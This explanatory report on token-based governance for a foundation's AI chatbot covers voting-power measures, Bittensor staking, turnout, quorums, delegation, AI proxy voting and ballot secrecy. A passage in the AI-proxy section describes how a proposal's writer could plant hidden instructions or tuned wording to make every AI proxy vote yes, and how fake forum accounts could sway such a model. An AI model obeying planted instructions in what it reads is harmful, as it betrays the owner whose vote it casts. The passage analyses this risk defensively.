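Finally, the foundation should apply the winning option to a test copy of the chatbot. New participants and the original voters, including those on the losing side, could then compare its answers on elections with the old version's without knowing which was which. If the voters who chose "more specific facts" preferred the old answers, the option may have been badly worded or the engineer may have misinterpreted it, and a different voting rule would not fix either problem.

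## Measure who holds the voting power

In the Inclusive.AI experiments, the researchers decided how many tokens each person had. In a live token vote, holdings depend on the market, so the foundation has to work out who holds the votes. Several measures are available, and they can give very different impressions of the same holders, so a project may be tempted to publish the most flattering one. In 2022, Axelsen and colleagues reported that regulators might exempt tokens from some financial rules if a "decentralized entity" issued them, but that no proposal had defined the term.

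### Five voters, four measures

Suppose five voters cast 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass.

The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same number of votes and approaches 1 when one voter out of many has them all. With n voters, the formula is

G = sum of the differences between all pairs of voters ÷ (n² × average holding)

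The ten pairs differ by 150 percentage points in total, and 150 ÷ (25 × 20) gives a Gini of 0.30.

The **Herfindahl-Hirschman index** is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.265. Dividing 1 by the index gives about 3.8, meaning the votes are as concentrated as if 3.8 equal voters held them.

Blockchain projects call the size of the **smallest coalition with a majority** the Nakamoto coefficient. It is the number of holders, counted from the largest down, whose combined votes pass the threshold. The two largest voters have 65 per cent of the votes between them, so the coefficient is two.

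The **Banzhaf index** measures how often a voter can change the result. With five voters, the other four can vote yes or no in 16 combinations. A voter's index is the number of those combinations in which the proposal passes only if that voter says yes, divided by the sum of these counts for all five voters.

| Share of votes | Times decisive | Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 50% |
| 25% | 4 | 16.7% |
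| 15% | 4 | 16.7% |
| 10% | 2 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 2 | 8.3% |

The voter with 25 per cent has no more power than the one with 15. Each can win with only the largest voter's support, and without it, each needs all three of the others. The lawyer John Banzhaf made this kind of argument in 1965 about the county board of Nassau, New York. Any two of the three members with the most votes had a majority, so the other three members' votes could never change a result.

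### What each measure misses

The Gini coefficient depends on which wallets are counted. Adding 95 empty wallets to the five voters raises it from 0.30 to 0.965, although the same people still win the same votes. It is also 0 whether two holders have half the votes each or a million holders have equal shares.

Empty wallets don't affect the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but the index also doesn't account for the share of votes needed to win. If one holder has 51 per cent of the votes and thousands of people share the rest, that holder can win any majority vote alone, yet the index is only about 0.26. That is slightly lower than for the five voters, none of whom can win alone. Competition authorities use the index to judge mergers, and under the 2023 US guidelines a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated. That cut-off concerns firms' power over prices and has no special meaning for a vote.

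The smallest majority coalition is the easiest measure to explain, but *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that it makes sense only where some threshold gives control, and that it contains no information about anyone outside the coalition. The threshold also has to fit the decision being measured. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026), a study of the validators who run a blockchain, uses thresholds of one third and two thirds of stake. For the five voters, the smallest coalition has one member at a third, two at a half and three at two thirds. If the foundation required two thirds to publish its model's weights, at least three of these voters would have to agree, but the largest could block publication alone.

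The Banzhaf index accounts for the threshold, but it treats every combination of voters as equally likely. Real voters form alliances. If the voters with 25 and 15 per cent always vote together, they act as a single voter with 40 per cent. The largest voter's Banzhaf share then falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and the share of each of the smallest voters doubles to 16.7 per cent.

The number of combinations doubles with every extra voter, so for 20,000 holders the foundation would have to estimate the Banzhaf index from a random sample of them. The index is most useful when a few holders have large blocks, because when every holding is small, Banzhaf shares are close to shares of the vote.

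All four measures should use the votes actually cast. A holder with 2 million of the foundation's 100 million tokens has 2 per cent of the supply, but a third of the votes in a typical vote, where 6 million tokens are cast.

### Wallets are not people

A blockchain lists wallets, and one owner may have many of them. If one person owns the wallets with 40 and 15 per cent of the voting power, that person has a majority alone, although counting by wallet suggests that a majority takes at least two holders.

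The opposite error is also possible, because the wallet with 40 per cent might belong to an exchange that holds tokens for 4,000 customers. If the exchange doesn't vote with those tokens, it has no voting power. If it does, as Buterin says some exchanges have, it is a single voter with 40 per cent. Other large wallets are contracts that hold a project's treasury or its staff's locked tokens, and these may never vote.

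Researchers look for indirect signs that wallets share an owner or interests. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) links addresses that hold the same governance tokens across several projects. Two linked addresses might belong to one owner, or to two investors with similar tastes. The foundation should therefore calculate each measure twice, once counting every wallet separately and once merging wallets suspected of having the same owner. If merging reduces the smallest majority coalition from 12 wallets to 3 suspected owners, the foundation should publish both numbers.

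### Voting-bloc entropy

Even separate people can act as one. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, group voters by what they want from a series of votes and then measure how the tokens are spread across the groups. Nobody can observe what voters want, so in practice the method uses their voting records:

1. Record how each account voted, or that it abstained, on ten successive proposals.
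2. Use a clustering program to sort the accounts into three groups with similar records.
3. Add up the tokens in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy from the largest group's share of the tokens.

The simplest version of the formula is

entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share)

The entropy is 0 if everyone is in one bloc and 1 if the largest bloc has half the tokens. If the five voters all act independently, the largest bloc is the single voter with 40 per cent, and the entropy is 1.32. If that voter and the one with 15 per cent always agree, they form a bloc of 55 per cent and the entropy falls to 0.86. The result is the same if they are one person with two wallets, so splitting tokens between wallets that vote alike doesn't raise the entropy.

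Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure on the exchange Uniswap, whose members hold a preliminary vote to build consensus before the binding one. Entropy fell from 0.78 in the preliminary round to 0.66 in the binding round, which means the largest bloc grew from about 58 to 63 per cent of tokens. They expected this fall, and a measure based only on balances would have shown no change. But divisive proposals may fail in the preliminary round, so agreement could rise even if nobody changed their mind.

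They then applied it to 34 DAOs. The paper gives averages for seven, and the last column here shows each average converted into the size of the largest bloc.

| DAO | Gini | Smallest majority coalition | Average entropy | Largest bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.997 | 20 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Arbitrum | 0.995 | 24 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Nouns | 0.779 | 35 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Gitcoin | 0.994 | 16 | 0.85 | 55% |
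| Uniswap | 0.999 | 28 | 0.74 | 60% |
| Decentraland | 0.972 | 6 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Aave | 0.995 | 9 | 0.54 | 69% |

The Gini coefficient is nearly useless here, because six of the seven DAOs score above 0.97. The entropy captures voting blocs, which a count of wallets misses. In Uniswap, it takes 28 wallets to control a majority, but one bloc holds about 60 per cent of the tokens in a typical run of votes. Fábrega and colleagues caution against ranking DAOs by entropy, which also varies a lot within each DAO, with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

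Choosing three groups limits the entropy to 1.58, because the largest group must have at least a third of the tokens. This limit applies even if thousands of voters decide independently.

A more serious weakness is that people can vote alike without anyone controlling them. If every member votes for an urgent security fix, the DAO looks captured. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving such proposals less weight or leaving them out, but somebody has to decide which ones qualify. A holder could hide a bloc by having some of its wallets vote the other way when the result is already certain. The method also needs public voting records, which a secret ballot would remove.

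The foundation would learn the most by tracking its own entropy over time or by comparing two groups that vote on the same questions. Optimism planned such a comparison between 100 randomly selected voters and 100 chosen through its existing web of trust, but had no results when the paper was published.

### How Bittensor turns stake into rewards

Concentration directly affects Bittensor because its rewards depend on a continuous vote weighted by stake. In each subnet, miners do the AI work, such as answering prompts, and validators score it. A validator's stake includes tokens that other holders have delegated to it.

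Suppose the five voters are validators with the same shares as before, and each divides 100 points among the subnet's miners. The largest validator gives 90 points to a miner it secretly owns. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how the network limits such favouritism. For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by validators who together hold at least half the stake, and cuts any higher score to that level.

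| Validator's stake | Points for the miner | Points after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 | 30 |
| 25% | 30 | 30 |
| 15% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |

The network multiplies each score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. The miner gets 25.5 points instead of the 49.5 it would get without the cut. But if the validator with 25 per cent joins the scheme and also gives 90 points, the two together hold more than half the stake, so the network cuts nothing and the miner gets 64.5.

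Miners and validators each receive 41 per cent of a subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner receives the rest. Miners divide their share in proportion to their totals. A validator earns more by holding more stake and by consistently backing the miners that the combined scores reward, and it can lose pay for scoring a miner too high. This encourages validators to agree with the majority of stake, whether or not the majority is right. Bittensor says that its guarantees assume an honest majority of stake.

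### Stake before the 2025 redesign

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how few wallets could form a majority of the stake. They collected daily records for all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets were enough for a majority.

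These percentages exaggerate the problem because they include miners, who own most of the wallets but don't need much stake and don't score anyone. The 95 empty wallets had the same effect. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of stake, with a range from 30 to 98 per cent, so they still had a majority in at least half of the subnets.

Departed wallets probably inflate the count as well. Lui and Sun describe subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but Maymin (2026) reports in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* that a subnet has room for only 256 participants at a time. A count of wallets would have been more informative than a percentage. The 1 to 2 per cent that Lui and Sun report for mid-sized subnets would be three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256.

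The choice of measure also changes how concentrated the validators appear. Their median Gini was 0.98, which suggests almost total concentration, but their median Herfindahl-Hirschman index was 0.060, which counts as unconcentrated under the older US antitrust cut-offs that Lui and Sun quote. That index is the same as for about 17 equal validators. Nine of those 17 could carry a vote that needs half the stake, and a group that small could coordinate easily.

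Lui and Sun also report that stake predicts pay better than performance does. For validators, this follows from the pay formula. A miner's own stake doesn't enter the formula for its pay, so the correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 between miners' stake and pay may arise because miners who earn more have more to stake.

Both authors work at FLock.io, which competes with Bittensor by running its own token-based network for training AI models. The paper has no statement of competing interests. The stake records are public, so the basic figures are easy to check, but the paper's interpretations and proposed remedy warrant more caution.

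That remedy is a cap, under which the network would ignore any stake above the amount held by the wallet at the 88th percentile, which is larger than 88 per cent of the others. In Lui and Sun's calculations, this raised the median majority coalition from between 1 and 2 per cent of wallets to about 20 per cent. Rules that shrink large stakes without capping them, such as a square root or a logarithm, only doubled or tripled it.

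But the calculation assumes that no stake moves between wallets. A large validator could evade this cap, like any other, by splitting its stake across several wallets, though the limit of 256 places would make this harder in a crowded subnet. Lui and Sun didn't test this, so the 20 per cent is a share of wallets, which could still belong to very few owners.

### Stake since the redesign

On 13 February 2025, the day after the data end, Bittensor gave each subnet its own token. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. Now the division depends on how investors move money between subnets. Scoring within a subnet was still weighted by stake in August 2026, according to Bittensor's *Implementation of the Yuma Consensus Epoch*.

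Nobody appears to have repeated Lui and Sun's study for the new system, but partial figures exist. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* reported in spring 2026 that in many of the 128 subnets, the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the circulating tokens. The exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator on the root network, where holders can stake without choosing a subnet. Gaspar, who owns the firm that supplied some of the data, stands to gain from interest in Bittensor, which makes these unflattering findings more believable.

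In taostats' *Subnet Metagraph*, a live table for one subnet, a validator's weight is its stake in the subnet's own token plus 18 per cent of its stake on the root network. The largest validator has about 60 per cent of the weight among the validators shown, and the next has 27 per cent. Because the largest has more than half the weight, its Banzhaf share is 100 per cent, and cutting scores to the level that half the stake supports can't restrain it. The two validators list the same internet address, which suggests that one operator runs both, although they may only share a host. This subnet may not be typical.

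Measuring each subnet separately can also hide how many validators they share. FlowSniper's *The Subnet Hierarchy* (2026) tracked 25 large validators and found that each operated in at least 108 of the 128 subnets. The report compares their yields but doesn't show how much stake they control. If the same few validators lead in most subnets, though, a coalition that forms in one subnet already has members in nearly all the others.

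## Plan for low turnout, delegates and AI proxies

Bittensor's validators vote constantly because the network pays them to. Most DAOs pay voters little or nothing, and few token holders vote. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,988 proposals from 216 DAOs that vote on Snapshot. On the average proposal, voters cast 6.3 per cent of the eligible votes, compared with the 70 to 80 per cent of shares that shareholders vote in US public companies. The top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power, and the largest voter had 37.5 per cent.

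Normal turnout is probably lower than 6.3 per cent, because the study included only the quarter of each DAO's proposals that drew the most votes.

### Why turnout figures disagree

Other sources give turnout figures from 1 to 30 per cent, mostly because they use different denominators. Suppose 400 people cast the 6 million tokens in the foundation's typical vote, 40 million of its 100 million tokens are locked, and holders have registered 20 million tokens to vote.

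| Votes counted | Compared with | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people | 20,000 holders | 2% |
| 6 million tokens | 100 million tokens issued | 6% |
| 6 million tokens | 60 million tokens in circulation | 10% |
| 6 million tokens | 20 million tokens registered to vote | 30% |

Cong and colleagues measured turnout as a share of tokens in circulation. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) reports that votes at Compound and Uniswap used less than 15 per cent of circulating tokens and less than 10 per cent of all tokens. Turnout is lowest when measured by people instead of tokens. Balietti and colleagues report that only 1 to 2 per cent of eligible voters took part in the latest votes that researchers had analysed.

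Average turnout also hides large differences between DAOs. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 54 DAOs that use the voting platform Tally. Turnout in the median DAO was 4.3 per cent of the token supply, but a few DAOs with high turnout raised the mean to 9.4 per cent.

The highest turnout figure is the least reliable. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites another paper for turnout "as low as 20–30% of token holders" on critical votes, which attract more people than routine ones. If the figure really is a share of holders, it is at least ten times what Balietti and colleagues report. The foundation should expect turnout nearer 2 per cent of holders and publish the raw counts so that readers can calculate turnout themselves.

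### Why small holders stay away

The long odds that make a small holder cheap to bribe also make voting a poor use of that holder's time. In money terms, voting is worthwhile only if

p × D > c

where p and D are, as before, the chance of settling the vote and the holder's loss from a bad decision, and c is the cost of casting an informed vote. Say that reading a proposal takes an hour, worth $20, and that the wrong result would cut the token's price by 1 per cent. The foundation's average holder would lose $50 and has a one in 1,000 chance of settling the vote. Voting is therefore worth 5 cents to that holder.

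Both D and p grow roughly in proportion to holdings, so the value of voting grows roughly with the square of holdings. A holder of 100,000 tokens would lose $1,000 and has about a one in 50 chance of settling the vote, so voting is worth about $20, just enough to cover the time it takes. By this arithmetic, anyone with fewer tokens should ignore the proposal. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that voters with more voting power took part more often at Compound, Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin, as this arithmetic predicts.

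Some small holders vote anyway out of interest or duty, and each vote matters more when others drop out. But the foundation can't expect reminders to overcome a gap between 5 cents and $20. It could hold fewer votes, as companies do when they save decisions for an annual meeting, or let holders delegate their votes.

### How a quorum can backfire

A quorum is supposed to stop a handful of voters from deciding for everyone, but it can give opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose the foundation requires 5 million votes, and supporters of a grant have 3 million tokens while opponents have 2.5 million. If everyone votes, the total is 5.5 million and the grant passes. If the opponents don't vote, the total is only 3 million and the grant fails.

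The foundation can remove this incentive by counting only votes in favour towards the quorum. If a proposal needs a majority and at least 2.5 million votes in favour, the grant passes whether or not the opponents vote.

A quorum can also block business that nobody opposes. Arbitrum set its quorum for constitutional changes at 5 per cent of all "votable" tokens, including those that nobody had registered to vote. In April 2025 there were about 4.3 billion votable tokens, according to a proposal on Tally to lower the quorum to 4.5 per cent. Even the lower quorum requires about 194 million tokens. A later proposal, *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, put the number of tokens delegated for voting at only 349 million, so more than half of those had to be voted to reach 4.5 per cent.

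The number of votable tokens was also growing, while the number delegated hardly changed. A copy of the later proposal on Goverland warned that the quorum would soon bring the DAO "to a standstill". It proposed setting the quorum at 40 per cent of delegated tokens for ordinary proposals and 50 per cent for constitutional ones.

Among the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, 11 had a quorum larger than all their delegated votes combined. In another 38, delegates could meet the quorum, and in 24 of these the largest delegate could meet it alone. The foundation could tie its quorum to the number of delegated tokens, with a fixed minimum so that a large holder can't lower it by withdrawing a delegation. If it can check identities, it should also require a minimum number of people, so that one delegate can't meet the quorum alone.

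### Facebook's 30 per cent rule

Facebook ran the largest test of a quorum for user votes. From 2009 it let users vote on some policy changes and promised to be bound by the result if 30 per cent of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.038% | about 270 million |
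| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.067% | about 300 million |

ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that the 2009 vote supported Facebook's new terms and that the company said it would adopt them even though the result wasn't binding. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that the company's general counsel had promised to lower the turnout threshold. The threshold was still 30 per cent in 2012.

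In December 2012, Facebook users voted by 589,141 to 79,731 to keep the existing policies rather than adopt new ones, DW reported. Facebook treated this 88 per cent majority as advice, and users lost their right to vote. Schrage (2012) wrote for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote* that "less than one percent" of users had taken part; the actual figure was less than a tenth of one per cent.

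Critics thought Facebook had designed the votes to fail. A proposal needed 7,000 user comments to reach a ballot, and *A Democracy called Facebook?* reports that only two of the eleven changes proposed in three years got that many. The Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote* objected that Facebook notified only the 2 million or so people who followed its governance page. It seems to be describing the June 2012 vote, since it reported 290,000 votes a day before the close. In December, according to Schrage, the company also used emails and news feeds. Turnout nearly doubled, but the vote still needed about 450 times as many people.

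The rule in effect counted everyone who ignored the vote as siding with the company, whether or not Facebook intended that. If the foundation copied it, 1.5 million of its 5 million users would have to vote. At Facebook's December 2012 turnout, about 3,300 would. Binding itself to a random panel's decision would be better, because the foundation would know in advance how many people will take part.

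### What delegates add and what they concentrate

With delegation, a holder assigns votes to a delegate, keeps the tokens, and can take the votes back at any time. The delegate reads each proposal on behalf of many people. Suppose 2,000 average holders who never vote assign the votes from their 10 million tokens to ten delegates who always vote. The foundation's typical turnout then rises from 6 million tokens to 16 million, although only ten more people have read the proposal.

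Delegation can leave power very concentrated. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues measured, the largest delegate had 42 per cent of delegated votes, the ten largest had 98 per cent, and two delegates were enough for a majority. Delegation may not have caused all of this concentration. In systems such as Compound's, holders must delegate their tokens before they can vote, even if only to themselves, so some of these "delegates" are large holders voting with their own tokens.

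Liquid democracy also lets delegates pass on the votes they receive. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben to Chloe, Chloe casts all three votes. If Chloe then delegates to Ana, the delegations form a loop and nobody casts the votes, so the software has to detect loops. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) also warns of "over-delegation", in which one or a few delegates end up with too many votes.

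Over-delegation can make decisions worse even when the delegates are experts. If eleven people each judge a technical question correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 75 per cent of the time. Delegating all their votes to an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time makes the group's decisions worse. But if only three of them would otherwise vote, their majority is right 65 per cent of the time, and delegating to the expert helps. Turnout in most DAOs is low enough that the case for some delegation is strong.

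This reasoning doesn't apply to the chatbot's political answers, where there may be no correct choice and a delegate needs to share the holder's values. Even a delegate who shares those values may not vote by them. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites research finding that people become more active once others delegate to them, but may also start following the majority.

The foundation could make delegations expire after a year, publish how each delegate voted and why, and let holders override their delegate on a single proposal. Madhwal and colleagues say that measures such as published reasons and easy re-delegation make delegates easier to challenge but don't prevent concentration of voting power. A cap on each delegate's votes, like any other cap, would need an identity check.

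### Giving votes to AI models

In 2026 Buterin proposed personal AI models that vote according to their owners' values. This could make voting almost effortless without concentrating votes in a few delegates. A foundation member might answer questions about politics and spending, and the model would then read each proposal, choose a vote and explain it. The member could have two days to change the vote. The model would hold a lot of information about its owner's politics, so it would need strong privacy protection.

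A February 2025 post on the Internet Computer blockchain's forum, headed *Proposal*, instead suggested giving AI models their own votes in the network's governance. The models would review changes to the network's code, and token holders could delegate their votes to them. The network would initially use models from suppliers such as DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and use trusted hardware to protect the answers from tampering. People would still oversee critical decisions and could revoke a model's votes if it behaved badly.

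The post claimed that AI is "inherently neutral and free from human bias". Other forum members disputed this, and one supporter then made the weaker claim that models have much less bias than any individual person. Another member, who had worked on AI voting, warned that nobody can predict how a model will handle an unusual case, and that giving a central authority the power to correct it could defeat the purpose. Supporters answered that models should start with a small share of votes and review only code. That is a sensible limit because tests can reveal whether code works but can't settle what a chatbot should say about elections.

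### What DAO-AI measured

Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. The system used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones far surpass. It gave the model the proposal, the forum discussion, the voting pattern and market data, and told it to choose the option that would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. For each proposal, the researchers calculated

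token agreement = tokens that voted the same way as the AI ÷ all tokens cast

and the same ratio for people:

headcount agreement = voters who voted the same way as the AI ÷ all voters

Both averaged 0.91. The AI chose the winning option in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the AI could stand in for an average voter.

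Token agreement is a poor test of that, because a proxy could earn a high average by copying the largest holders. Suppose one holder of the foundation's tokens casts 4 million votes for a proposal and 400 small holders cast 2 million against it. An AI that votes yes scores 0.67 on tokens, although it agrees with only one of the 401 voters.

Most of these votes were also easy to predict. The winning side had 94 per cent of the tokens on average. In the separate sample that Cong and colleagues studied, voters approved 97.5 per cent of the proposals that came from a project's own managers, so a program that always voted for them would have matched nearly all of those results without reading the proposals. Using only the information available when each proposal opened, before any votes were cast, the AI still matched 91.7 per cent of outcomes.

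The 156 contested proposals, on which the winning option had at most 60 per cent of the tokens, are more informative. The AI matched the result on only 54 per cent of them. On the 118 with a for-or-against choice, it matched 58 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Token agreement fell to 0.45, but headcount agreement was 0.67. The AI was therefore nearer to the majority of people than to the large holders on close votes, which is evidence against simple copying. But the winning options in this group averaged only 37 per cent of the tokens, which is oddly low when most of the votes were two-way, so some of the recorded results may be wrong.

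Market data don't support the claim either. The token's price rose after 46 to 52 per cent of the two-way decisions that the AI supported, about as often as after the decisions that DAOs made. Jansen and Verdot cite another AI assistant that agreed with 97 per cent of past human decisions, but the same objections apply to that figure.

DAO-AI pursued one goal for everybody, so none of this tests Buterin's idea. A personal proxy should predict its owner's vote, especially when the owner disagrees with the majority. If a member sides with the majority on 90 proposals out of 100, a proxy that always copies the majority is 90 per cent accurate but gets all ten dissenting votes wrong. The foundation should ask members to vote on proposals that their proxies haven't seen, then report the proxies' accuracy on dissenting votes separately.

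### Shared errors, planted text and suppliers

Proxies that run on the same model can all make the same mistake, whereas human voters make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. Suppose 2,000 average holders use proxies, and each proxy has a 5 per cent chance of misreading its owner's wishes. If the errors are independent, about 100 proxies cast a total of 500,000 tokens the wrong way. But if the shared model misinterprets an ambiguous phrase, all 10 million tokens could go the wrong way, which is more than people cast in a typical vote.

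Supporters of the Internet Computer plan suggested taking a consensus of all available models. This protects against a fault in one of them, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

A proposal's text is part of the input to AI proxies, so its writer may be able to influence their votes. The text might contain hidden instructions to vote yes, or wording that makes the model more likely to do so. If the model is public, the writer can test thousands of drafts on it in private and submit the one that works best. DAO-AI's model was also instructed to count positive and negative forum comments, so one person with many accounts could influence it without changing the proposal.

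Jansen and Verdot recommend statistical checks for outliers, which could catch a few unusual votes. The checks would miss a text that leads every proxy to vote the same way, because no vote would stand out. Trusted hardware can show that nobody altered the model's answer, but not that the proposal was honest. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains and found no unified account of the security risks when AI takes part in governance. For now, a person should check any vote that proxies could decide.

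The model's supplier also has power over a proxy, because it can change how the model answers political questions, raise the price or withdraw the service. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026, any proxy that depended on it would have stopped voting. The Internet Computer post called for open-source models whose behaviour people can verify, which would largely solve this problem, but its first stage relied on outside suppliers, some of them with closed models. Open weights also don't settle who writes the default instructions. One supporter replied that humans would control the prompts, but that would give the power to the people who write them.

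The foundation could start by letting AI proxies recommend votes, then let them vote on small grants. It could still require members to vote themselves on the model's political answers and on whether to publish the model. It should report how many votes members cast through each AI model. It should also exclude proxy votes from the quorum, because software that votes every time would meet any quorum even if no member had read the proposal.

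## Keep ballots secret and the count checkable

An AI proxy needs information about its owner's politics. In most DAOs, anyone else can get that information too, because the voting platform publishes how each account voted. Projects often call such votes both transparent and private, which conflates four separate properties.

| Property | Meaning | Ordinary DAO vote | Paper ballot in a booth |
|---|---|---|---|
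| Public record | Anyone can see the votes and recount them | Yes | Only for observers at the count |
| Pseudonymity | The record shows accounts instead of names | Yes | No, officials have a list of who voted |
| Ballot secrecy | Nobody else can find out how a person voted | Only until someone identifies the account | Yes |
| Receipt-freeness | Voters can't prove to anyone how they voted | No | Yes, if nobody takes photographs |

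Ballot secrecy protects people who want to hide their votes, but it does little to stop people from selling them, because a seller is willing to show the buyer proof. In a receipt-free system, voters cannot prove how they voted, and few buyers will pay without proof.

Secrecy also makes a count harder to check. If a system reveals only the winner, every ballot stays secret but nobody can tell whether the result is right. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, introduces the cryptography that can keep ballots secret while making the count checkable.

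Some people defend public voting. *State of Private Voting 2026*, a comparison of twelve voting protocols by PSE (Privacy Stewards of Ethereum), reports that some members use the votes of delegates they trust as a guide. Delegates who vote in secret could also promise one thing and do another. PSE suggests hiding ordinary members' choices while making delegates vote in public, as members of parliaments do. The foundation could sensibly adopt that rule.

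PSE develops two of the twelve protocols, and Guilding, Valov and Serrano (2025) wrote the report with Shutter Network, which develops two more. The report's descriptions of how the protocols work are therefore more useful than its ratings.

### What a wallet reveals

A blockchain address is a string of letters and digits, but votes listed by address can still be traced to people. They use the same address for other things. Suppose a member of the foundation sells a bicycle to a colleague, who pays in cryptocurrency. The colleague now knows the member's address and can look up its balance, its payments and every public vote it has cast. An exchange that checked the member's passport before sending tokens to the address can do the same. Some people identify themselves by registering a readable name for their address or posting the address on a forum.

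Switching to a new wallet gives a member only limited privacy. If the member moves tokens from the old wallet to the new one, the ledger shows the transfer. If the tokens come through an exchange instead, someone who knows that the member owns 5,137 of them can search for a wallet with that balance. The record is also permanent, so one slip can connect a person to votes from years earlier. Votes on how a chatbot answers political questions reveal a good deal about the person's politics.

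### What the blockchain recorded for Inclusive.AI

Sharma and colleagues claim several of these advantages for Inclusive.AI. They say it pseudonymises participants' identifiers, keeps immutable decision records, and makes decisions "traceable in blockchain". They add that auditors can inspect how people agreed on a model update and which arguments they heard.

The blockchain recorded much less than that. Each participant got a new wallet at sign-up, and a smart contract on Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, issued voting tokens to that wallet. The votes were signed messages sent to Snapshot, and the chats went into the team's own database. In an off-chain vote, Snapshot collects the messages through a service called the Sequencer. They then go into a file-storage network such as IPFS, according to Tally's *Snapshot polls*.

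Snapshot's *the technical architecture* describes data on IPFS as easy to verify, which is true of the votes stored there. A reader can check each signature and recount the votes using the token balances on the blockchain. IPFS also identifies a file by a fingerprint of its contents, so changing a vote would change the fingerprint. But fingerprints can't show that a vote is missing. If the service had dropped 10 of the 114 participants' votes, those 10 people could have noticed, but an outside reader would have had no reason to suspect it.

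Readers also have to take the team's word that each wallet belonged to a different person and that the saved chats are complete. Tally's *Onchain vs offchain voting* adds that off-chain votes still need a trusted third party to count them accurately and carry out the result.

Pseudonymity protected participants better here than in most DAOs, because their wallets were new and had no history. But it did not hide them from the researchers, who must have matched votes to survey answers to compare how Democrats and Republicans voted.

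Even a complete record would cover only the decision, not what a developer then trained a model to do. Allen and colleagues note that organisations are fairly often suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the record could serve as evidence of due diligence in a legal dispute. The foundation would also need evidence about the model itself to use the record that way.

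### Permanent records and the right to erasure

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data, and it gives extra protection to data about political opinions. Public blockchains keep every entry permanently, so they are a poor place to store either kind of data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The draft had advised against storing personal data in a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, according to heise online's *Right to erasure*. The EDPB's report on the public consultation (2026) lists erasure and whether wallet addresses are personal data among the recurring concerns.

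The final text leaves designers to guess at some points. The law firm Slaughter and May complains in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the text gives no concrete example of a lawful use of a public blockchain that anyone can join. The firm also wanted more guidance on when encryption or hashing, which turns data into a fingerprint, makes the data anonymous.

The foundation would be safer keeping individual votes off the blockchain. It could store them in an ordinary database, publish one fingerprint of the whole set, and delete the votes when the period for challenging the result ends. Until then, an auditor could recount the votes and check them against the fingerprint. No recount would be possible after the deletion, so the foundation would give up a permanent public record to respect the right to erasure.

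Encrypting the votes and leaving them on a public blockchain is riskier, because the encryption has to stay secure for as long as the record exists. None of the twelve protocols that PSE compared resists known attacks by quantum computers, so a powerful enough quantum computer could one day decrypt ballots cast in 2026.

### Hiding votes until the deadline

**Commit and reveal** is the simplest private method.

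1. Each voter picks a choice and a long random number, and publishes a fingerprint of the two together.
2. After the deadline, each voter publishes the choice and the number.
3. The software checks that they match the fingerprint, then counts the vote.

Without the random number, anyone could compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. No committee holds a key, so there is nobody to collude with. The weakness is that every voter has to return to reveal their vote. Suppose the foundation's members commit 3.1 million tokens to yes and 2.9 million to no. If yes voters with 300,000 tokens forget to reveal, the proposal fails. A large holder can also wait to see what others reveal before deciding whether to reveal at all. Once revealed, each voter's choice is public.

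**Threshold encryption** removes the second step for voters. In Shutter's Shielded Voting, a committee jointly creates a public key, and each member keeps one share of the matching secret key. Voters' devices encrypt their choices with the public key. After the deadline, committee members release their shares. Once enough shares are out, anyone can work out the secret key, open the votes and check the count.

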